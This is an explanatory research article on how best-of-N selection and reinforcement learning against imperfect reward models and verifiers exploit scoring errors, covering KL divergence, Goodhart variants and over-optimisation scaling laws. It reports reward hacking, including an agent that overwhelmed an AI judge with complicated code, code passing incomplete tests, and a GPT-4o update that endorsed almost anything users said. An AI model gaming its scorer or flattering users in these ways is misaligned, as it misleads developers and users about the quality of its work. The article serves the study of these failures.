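# Search against imperfect reward models and verifiers: how selection exploits scoring errors, and what limits the damage

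## What does it mean to search against a reward model or verifier?

A language model can give many different answers to one question, because it draws each word from a probability distribution. Developers generate a batch of answers, score them with a second program and keep the one with the highest score, or they train the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Both methods search the model's possible outputs for ones that the scorer rates highly. Because scorers make mistakes, the search can also find bad answers that score well, and a longer search has more chances to find them.

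Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which uses GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second language model on those labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, the second ranked them, and the system returned the top one without checking it against an answer key. The system therefore returns a wrong solution whenever a wrong one gets the highest estimate, which is unavoidable if all 100 are wrong.

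The base model, which many papers call the reference policy, is the model that generates candidates before any selection or further training. The scorer is a verifier, which here means anything that judges outputs during a search. Its score is the proxy reward, which the search maximises. The true reward is the quality the score is meant to measure, in this case whether the solution is correct. The scorer is useful because the proxy and true rewards agree much of the time.

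### Training a reward model

Word problems have answer keys, but most of what people want from a language model, such as a good summary or a considerate reply, does not. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers show annotators pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and use these preferences to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.

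The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how training uses this formula. The developer takes a pretrained language model and adds a small output layer that produces a single number. For each recorded comparison, the model scores both answers, and the formula turns the difference into a probability for the choice the annotator made. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss across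 the whole set of comparisons.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Each label also carries little information. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of answers to someone who asked who the president of South Africa is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more polite, and the label does not record which of these qualities mattered. Whatever the reward model rewards has to come from regularities across many thousands of such pairs.

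Reward models can also learn from right-or-wrong labels, as the GSM8K verifier did. Lambert calls this type an outcome reward model, because its labels depend only on the final answer, and contrasts it with a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning.

### Verifiers that rank and verifiers that accept or reject

A reward model ranks candidates, and there is nearly always a single best one. Many other verifiers only accept or reject each candidate. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a typical range of these in its experiments. For some questions, the answer must match a reference string exactly. For mathematics, a program checks whether two expressions are equivalent, so 1/2 and 0.5 both pass. Generated code must pass every test case supplied with the problem. For general knowledge, a judge (a language model prompted to assess another model's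 output) is given the question, the reference answer and the proposed answer, and outputs yes or no. A proof checker is also this kind of verifier, accepting a formal proof only if each step follows from the rules.

An accept/reject verifier doesn't rank the outputs it accepts, so a search can't use it to choose among them. Its harmful mistake is the false positive, a wrong output that it accepts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give the standard example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs those tests omit. The test runner correctly reports that the code passed, but the test suite covers too little.

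In practice developers mix the two. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give a yes or no on each item in a list of criteria for each question. The score, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the criteria met as a share of the total weight. Anthropic's 2025 model announcement, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, describes using verdicts and then rankings on a benchmark of software repairs. Anthropic generated several attempts at each repair, discarded those that broke the tests visible in the code repository, and had a scoring model choose among the rest. It did not use hidden tests to make the choice.

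### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Best-of-N is one of the two main ways to apply a score, and it generalizes the GSM8K procedure. It draws N candidates independently from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so with N = 1 it is just the base model. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but every query requires N generations.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model produces answers, the verifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated model then produces the next batch, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps. Most of the computation happens during training, and afterwards a single answer per question is enough. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback when the score comes from a reward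 model fitted to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when it comes from automatic checks such as test suites or answer keys.

In the first of these, developers commonly maximise not the bare score but

average proxy reward − τ × (KL divergence from the base model),

where τ is a number they choose. Liu and colleagues explain the subtraction as a guard against the model drifting far from where it started and exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

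### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each output of the new process, we divide its probability under that process by its probability under the base model and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new process's outputs, measured in nats. If the new process makes each of its outputs e² (about 7.4) times as probable as under the base model, the divergence is 2 nats. If the probabilities haven't changed, it is zero.

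OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats this divergence as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place, and uses a simple case to show why. Suppose someone keeps drawing from the base model until an output lands in some chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draw lands in that set. Sampling until an answer scores in the top 1% therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

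For best-of-N the usual formula is

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

We can derive the formula by replacing each output's score with its rank u, the fraction of base-model outputs that score no higher. If draws never tie, u for a single draw is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). That density is also the ratio of new to old probability, so the divergence is the average of log N + (N−1)·log u under best-of-N. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N.

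| N | log N | (N−1)/N | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

The distance grows very slowly with N. Going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 takes sixty times the work and adds about 4 nats. Once N is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats. Best-of-100 moves 3.6 nats, compared with 4.6 for the top-1% rule, because the best of a hundred draws falls outside the top 1% more than a third of the time.

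*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However many draws one takes, selection can at most make the good output nearly certain, which puts the result no more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The formula already gives 1.4 nats at N = 10, and it keeps rising without limit as N grows. The bound is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, so that the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the N draws. Long free-form text can meet that condition at moderate N, but one-word answers usually do not, and for them the formula can overstate the distance badly.

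### What stands in for true reward

We can only tell whether a search has gone wrong by measuring true reward separately from the score, which is difficult. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert recalls that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model would endorse almost anything users told it. The training run had looked good on the company's own metrics.

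Human ratings are the most direct substitute, but they are expensive. Studying the effect of search takes a great many of them, because the differences are small and must be measured at many levels of search. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons and searched against the proxies. Because scoring an output with the gold model takes only some computation, they could track proxy and true reward together however far the search went.

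The method gains precision by measuring only the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. It misses the gap between those labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Raters can be fooled, and they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The stand-in may also share the proxy's errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) evaluated small reward models with a larger one trained on the same data. Because of this risk, they added a judge that was not trained on that data. Mahmoud and colleagues used three judges from different companies and treated the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth, though it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

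For code, researchers can keep some tests hidden from the search and run them afterwards. For mathematics, they have the answer key, which is about as close to true reward as anyone gets but can still contain errors. One of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print is about leftover sodas at a party. The printed solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk and gets 11 left over instead of 14.

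### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Over-optimisation means searching past the point where true reward begins to fall while proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues present it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Over-optimisation concerns average rewards, and seeing it requires plotting both true and proxy reward against the amount of search.

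Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward because of the scorer's errors rather than the output's quality, and a single output can do it. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes an example from training an agent against the benchmark's own verifier, which included an AI judge. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge into passing them. The developers stopped this by adding a style check.

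Papers use the term "reward hacking" differently. Eisenstein and colleagues treat reward hacking, reward gaming and reward over-optimisation as names for one phenomenon. Moya and colleagues adopt a formal definition from 2022 that is closer to over-optimisation, in which a proxy is hackable if some change to the model would raise its average proxy reward and lower its average true reward. Reward hacking can, however, occur without over-optimisation. Suppose a base model solves 40% of a set of problems and almost never gives a wrong answer that passes the tests. After some training it solves 60%, and another 10% of its answers are wrong but pass. This is reward hacking, but the model is still much better than before. Suppose further training brings it to 50% solved and 45% wrong but passing. This is over-optimisation, because the tests now accept 95% of its answers, up from 70%, while it solves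 fewer problems than it did before the further training.

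## Why does picking the highest score pick out the scorer's mistakes?

In an auction for drilling rights, several oil companies estimate the value of a tract of land and bid accordingly. Even if the estimates are right on average, some are too high and some too low, and the winner is usually a company that guessed too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports figures from a review of the subject. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Those totals don't show what the land was worth, so classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 are cleaner evidence. The winning bid in those auctions averaged $10.01. More bidders make the problem worse. Groups of three or four earned part of the profit that theory predicted, but groups of six or seven lost money.

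Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to best-of-N, with candidate answers in place of bidders. An answer can score highly because it is good, because the scorer overrates it, or both. The winner therefore tends to be both better and more overrated than the average candidate.

Picking the highest score tends to select an overestimated option even when the scorer is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for any choice based on uncertain estimates. Its simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

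### Ordinary noise

Candidate answers usually do differ in quality, so selection brings a real gain along with the illusory one. Suppose that

score = quality + error,

where quality and error are independent and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If an answer scores s, how much of s is quality? The two parts have the same distribution, so on average they contribute equally. They add up to s, so the expected quality is s/2.

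The score has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The winning score in best-of-100 therefore averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. Half of that, about 1.77, is true quality, and the other half is error.

With unequal variances, the share of the score that reflects quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

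which Gao and colleagues prove for the normal case. If the error variance is 3 instead of 1, the winning score at N = 100 goes up to 5.02, but its true quality goes down to 1.25. A noisier scorer thus gives a more impressive winning score and a worse answer.

The share doesn't depend on N, so true quality never falls as N grows in this model. It reaches 2.29 at N = 1,000 and 2.72 at N = 10,000. No other way of choosing from the scores alone would do better. Halving every score would give estimates of quality that are right on average, but leave the candidates in the same order.

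Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its current instruction. The system scored them on a small set of questions and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. The scoring error comes from which questions happen to be in the set, so a larger set reduces it. Hu and Tang measured true quality on 600 other questions not used for selection. In a preregistered study, the final instruction's score on the selection questions exceeded its accuracy on the other 600 by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

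They also compared the size of the curse with a formula like the one above, extended to allow for errors that the candidates share and for the rule that a new version must beat the old one. For changes adopted in the first round with 16 questions, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and they observed 9.1. The formula was much less accurate for individual tasks. On a task that involved sorting banking queries, it predicted 7.0 points and they observed 12.9, though each task had only four to six such changes to average over.

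A learned reward model differs from a small test set in that it makes the same error each time it scores the same answer, so averaging repeated scores can't remove the error. But the arithmetic of selection is the same for both, because it depends only on how errors vary from one candidate to another.

Repeated selection can do harm even when the noise is normally distributed. If nearly every proposed rewrite is slightly worse than the current instruction, and the differences are small compared with the noise, the system will keep adopting rewrites that only look better. Hu and Tang prove that if each round uses fresh questions and all proposals are equally harmful, true quality drifts downwards while every adopted change shows a gain. The premise is realistic, since only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round of their experiments were improvements. Their exploratory runs showed this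 decline, but their preregistered runs, which reused the same questions from round to round, did not. Best-of-N chooses only once, from one pool of candidates, so it avoids this round-by-round decline.

### A rare, badly overrated output

One small change to the normal model makes best-of-N fail. Suppose the base model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a particular bad output, perhaps one containing a phrase that the reward model overrates. This output has a true quality of −5 but scores higher than all the others. The other outputs behave as before.

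The chance that N draws all miss the bad output is 0.999^N, so the chance of meeting it at least once is 1 − 0.999^N. Whenever it turns up, it wins. Otherwise the winner is an ordinary one, whose average quality we can call q(N). Then

average true quality = 0.999^N × q(N) − 5 × (1 − 0.999^N).

At N = 45, for example, this is 0.956 × 1.56 − 5 × 0.044, or about 1.27.

| N | Quality of an ordinary winner, q(N) | Chance of meeting the bad output | Average true quality |
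|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.1% | −0.005 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.03 |
| 45 | 1.56 | 4.4% | 1.27 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.13 |
| 350 | 2.07 | 29.5% | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | −2.32 |

Average quality peaks near N = 45. There, one more candidate improves an ordinary winner by about 0.006, but it also brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of replacing an answer of quality 1.56 with one of quality −5, an expected loss of about 0.007. After that, the benefit of an extra candidate keeps shrinking, but the potential loss does not. By N = 350, the search is no better than taking the model's first answer, even though the winning score has kept rising.

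This error is very hard to notice before the search begins. It lowers the average quality of the base model's outputs by only 0.005, and someone who inspected 200 random outputs would miss it 82% of the time. Yet best-of-1,000 returns it in 63% of cases. The result of the search depends on how accurate the scorer is on the outputs that win, and as N grows, these come from a smaller and smaller fraction at the top of the ranking.

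*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a similar point about models that predict the outcome of a treatment. In its example, a straight-line model predicts that the outcome improves as the treatment size increases from 0 to 1. The historical data cover that range evenly, and the model's average squared error on them can be arbitrarily small. The optimiser therefore picks the maximum treatment, for which the real outcome is zero. Randomly assigning treatments in the historical data removes bias from other differences between the cases that got large and small treatments, and using separate data to fit and evaluate the model keeps chance patterns in the fitting data from inflating its measured accuracy. Neither prevents this error, because the straight line is the wrong shape at the point the optimiser picks.

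### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The more familiar wording, about a measure that becomes a target, comes from later writers on accounting and education. Goodhart's version fits reward models more closely because a reward model is a statistical regularity, learned from answers in which certain features went along with human approval.

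*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a proxy and a goal can break down under optimisation.

In the **regressional** case, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. The normal model above is an example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It makes the result worse than its score suggests, but in the normal model more selection still helps.

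**Extremal** effects occur when selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as with the rare output worth −5. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A simple model may fit well over the observed range and badly outside it, as the straight line did. Or the relationship itself may change, as when wind is too strong for a gauge and the readings come out too low. Both can affect a reward model because it learns from a limited sample. A training set of 1,000 pairs of answers would contain a 1-in-1,000 output only about twice. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate.

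In the **causal** case, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. Suppose informative answers are better and also longer. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and optimisation against it yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only when someone intervenes to change the proxy. Picking the longest answers from an existing pool isn't such an intervention, and it still yields informative answers, because length in that pool comes from information. If training teaches a model to pad its answers, length no longer indicates information.

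In the **adversarial** case, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. According to a traditional story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The Gaia2 agent that overwhelmed an AI judge with complicated code comes closer to deliberate manipulation.

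A single feature can fall into more than one of these categories. Gao and colleagues also use length as an example of an extremal effect. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length the data never reached.

The categories also help explain why true reward falls in experiments. Gao and colleagues point out that if regressional effects with normal noise were the only effect, true reward would always rise with proxy reward. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so something else must have contributed. They think extremal errors were mainly responsible, which is plausible, but they didn't test this separately. Their formula also allows for noise that isn't normal, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that errors with heavy enough tails can make the highest-scoring outputs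 worse without any change of regime.

### Can true quality turn more than once?

In the example with the rare bad output, true quality rises to a single peak and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues tried to establish which shapes are possible in general. They rank all the base model's outputs by proxy score, so that each has a percentile u between 0 and 1. The winner of best-of-N has density N·u^(N−1) on this scale, as in the derivation of the KL formula, so its average true reward is

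f(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N·u^(N−1) du,

where r(u) is the true reward of an output at percentile u.

Their theorem concludes that f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It rests on these assumptions:

- No two outputs have the same score, so the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- Stronger search consistently favours higher percentiles. Best-of-N satisfies this, because going from N candidates to a larger number M multiplies the density at u by (M/N)·u^(M−N), which increases with u. The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with N must also increase with u. For best-of-N it is 1/N + log u, so this holds too.
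- True reward is bounded. The theorem also requires it to be non-negative, but adding a constant to every reward takes care of that.

These assumptions aren't quite enough. Suppose outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score have a true reward of 1, as do those above the 99th, and all others have 0. The average true reward is then 0.41 at N = 1, 0.63 at N = 3, 0.29 at N = 25 and 0.95 at N = 300. It rises, falls and rises again, which contradicts the theorem. The proof fails because it applies a result about averages of a fixed function to one that changes with N. For best-of-N, the conclusion does hold if r(u) has at most one turning point, meaning that true quality changes direction at most once as one moves up the proxy ranking.

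With that condition added, four patterns remain. Their names come from Khalaf and colleagues, who write "reward hacking" where we write "over-optimisation".

| Pattern | True reward as N grows | True quality along the proxy ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | rises all the way, or dips only near the bottom |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | rises, then falls near the top |
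| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | falls, then rises near the top |
| Immediate decline | falls throughout | falls all the way, or rises only near the bottom |

Under the normal model, results improve monotonically as N grows, and adding the rare bad output produces reward hacking. The least familiar pattern is grokking, in which results get worse before they improve. Suppose half of a model's answers are refusals worth 0, 45% are confident errors worth −1, and 5% are correct answers worth 1. A judge ranks correct answers highest, then confident errors, then refusals. A single draw is worth −0.40 on average, and best-of-3 is worth −0.59 because it mostly replaces refusals with errors. By N = 20, the samples usually include at least one correct answer, and the average rises to 0.28. Testing only small values of N would therefore suggest that this judge was useless.

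Khalaf and colleagues predict the pattern from whether quality is rising or falling at each end of the ranking. This is too simple when N starts at 1, because it also matters where quality changes direction. If quality climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the ranking and then falls steadily back to 0 at the top, best-of-2 averages 0.37, against 0.50 for a single draw, even though quality rises at the low end.

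The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is an overstatement, since the theorem also allows monotonic improvement. In slides presenting the work, Khalaf and colleagues more accurately describe the result as at most one extremum. This is useful because a single peak is fairly easy to find from a sample of outputs with known true rewards, and their tuning method, HedgeTune, relies on this.

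Whether true reward eventually falls as N increases depends on how the scorer ranks the highest-scoring responses. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true one. True reward rose and then fell as N increased, and reversing the top 5% was enough to do damage. This shows how little error is needed, but not how often real reward models make such errors, because the researchers built the error in. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, and searched among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some of these runs, true reward again rose and then fell. Together with the results of Gao and colleagues, these runs indicate that a fall is common when searching against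 a learned reward model, but it would not happen with a scorer that ranks the highest-scoring responses correctly.

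## How does true quality change as the search grows?

In most experiments, true quality rises quickly over the first few candidates and then more slowly, and with some scorers it eventually falls. Cobbe and colleagues saw a fall in 2021 with a 6-billion-parameter verifier on GSM8K math problems, using the answer key to measure true quality. They solved more test problems as they raised the number of candidate solutions per problem to 400, but fewer beyond that. They attributed the fall to the growing risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

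Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer worked better than taking only the top-ranked one. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. The verifier's ranking was therefore still useful in a very large search, even though its top-ranked solution had become less reliable.

### Measuring the whole curve

A year later, Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in enough detail to fit formulas to it. They started with a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. The 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained each proxy reward model on 90,000 of these and used the rest for validation. They always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. They then searched against the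 proxies with best-of-N and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They shifted the gold scores so that the base model averages 0, and scaled them to have variance 1.

With both methods, average gold reward rose and then fell. The formulas use the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL:

best-of-N: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the search method. Roughly, α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

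For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which the usual formula converts to about 147 candidates.

| N | KL in nats | d | True reward |
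|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Best-of-10 gets 83% of the maximum gain, and sampling ten times the optimal number of candidates loses only about 6% of it. The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. In this example that is 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates. Under this law, the gain is fairly insensitive to the choice of N because KL grows only with the logarithm of N.

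For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, true reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, which is a KL of 7.4 nats. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises its height to 1.79. True reward also declines more gradually after the peak than it does for best-of-N. The gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the KL of the peak, whatever the coefficients.

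Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different ones rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They tried a version with a finite slope there, but it extrapolated substantially worse. The best-of-N formula has better support. They chose it using results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running the search up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it predicted the new results well. They had less success finding a formula for the proxy scores, which grew only roughly in proportion to d, so a straight line did not fit.

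### What the two coefficients might mean

The normal model, in which score equals quality plus independent noise, helps explain the best-of-N formula. When quality and noise both have variance 1, the winner's score is close to 2d and its true quality is close to d. For example, at N = 10,000, d is 2.87 and true quality is 2.72. In this model, α is therefore about 1, which is half the slope of the proxy score, and β is zero.

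Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients similarly. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart effects, the ordinary selection of noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal effects, in which the reward model fails on outputs unlike those it learned from. In the comments on Leo Gao's online summary of the paper, one reader doubted that Goodhart effects separate this neatly. The reply was that only noise like that in the normal model can be separated cleanly, and that the rest is "a bit blurry".

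A formula with this shape has since turned up in work with real human ratings. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, considered a search that gently raises the probability of high-scoring items, multiplying each probability by an exponential function of the score. They proved that for small KL the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

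A√KL + B × KL,

which is the best-of-N formula with A for α and B for −β. The first coefficient is A = √2 × Cov(quality, score) / (standard deviation of the score), and in the normal model above it comes to exactly 1. B depends on how the relationship between quality and score changes away from the average. It is zero in the normal model.

They estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items in several collections of summaries, translations and stories, then predicted the gains on the rest. Including B reduced the prediction error by 34% on one set of summaries but by only 6% on the stories, where the improvement could be chance. They checked the formula only up to 0.10 nats, which is less than best-of-2 uses, and they caution that a negative B doesn't imply that quality will eventually fall. Almost any smooth curve looks like a straight line with a slight bend over a short enough range, so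 this fit is less surprising than that of Gao and colleagues' formula, which still worked at 10 nats.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality peaked higher and then declined more slowly when the reward model was larger. For best-of-N, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so the benefit of a larger reward model came entirely from a smaller β. These trends let them predict the peak for a reward model of a given size.

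More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 reduced it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Larger reward models needed about as much data as smaller ones to pass that 2,000 threshold, though Gao and colleagues say that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may not hold in general.

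They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to best-of-1,000 selection, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If that were generally true, developers could judge a reward model's robustness without running a search.

The size of the policy, the model that produces the answers, mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from the search. But true reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. They tested only these two sizes.

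### Comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning

At the same KL, reinforcement learning had gained less true reward than best-of-N, and it reached a much higher KL before over-optimising. But KL grows differently in the two methods, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning is a weaker or safer form of search. For best-of-N, KL grows with log N. In reinforcement learning, where each update builds on the last, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a KL penalty.

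Some of that movement may have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose training makes a model begin every answer with a greeting that the base model uses once in 22,000 answers, and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is log 22,000, or 10 nats, the same as for best-of-60,000 sampling. If greetings affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, both stay the same. But a change that exploits a flaw in the scorer can do a lot of damage even when the KL is small.

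Gao and colleagues also plotted true reward against proxy reward, which best-of-N and reinforcement learning both maximise. The two methods' curves looked much more alike than when plotted against KL. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same true reward, but its true reward peaked higher. So KL is useful for describing how far one method has moved from the initial policy, and for comparing reward models under that method, but a KL limit chosen for best-of-N can't be applied to reinforcement learning. In their setup, a KL penalty during training had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier.

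### Limits of the gold model

An experiment with a gold model can't detect a mismatch between the labels and what people want. leogao's post suggests that this mismatch "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of specifying a goal for an AI system.

In an example from Gao and colleagues, the gold model scores a wrong answer above the correct one. They asked the base model what is full of holes but still holds water, and ranked the answers with a 12-million-parameter proxy. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge" (gold score 0.48), best-of-100 a sentence about tornadoes (−0.34), and best-of-30,000 a sentence about potholes (0.55). The proxy score rose each time. A curve based on gold scores would therefore show an improvement from the sponge answer to the pothole answer. The gold score fell and then rose on this question, whereas the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many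 questions.

### Has the curve held up on newer models?

*Whether or Where?* (2026) separates three questions about best-of-N: whether true quality starts to fall as N grows, at what N it does, and how fast it falls. Recent experiments provide better evidence on some of these questions than on others, and most reveal more about the rise in quality than about the fall.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) came closest to repeating the original setup. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts they generated 8,192 responses, enough to take best-of-N to about 8 nats. They mainly asked how the highest achievable true reward depends on M, the number of comparisons.

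They first proved an upper limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the KL budget, and p is the probability that a given response suits the prompt. The first part of the limit holds even for a perfect scorer, since a search that moves K nats can't gain more than σ√(2K). The second part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are suitable on average, and the data provides no way to distinguish between responses it doesn't include. A search can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the highest of n normal draws grows like √(2 log n). If p were 1% and M were 100,000, a KL budget above 7.6 nats would not raise the limit.

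In the experiments, the highest true reward over all tested values of N grew almost exactly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a formula linear in M. A formula using log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference between the two was clear only for the larger proxies. The fit held down to 600 comparisons, which suggests that the threshold of 2,000 was specific to the earlier setup. The trend also held with enough noise added to reverse about a third of the labels.

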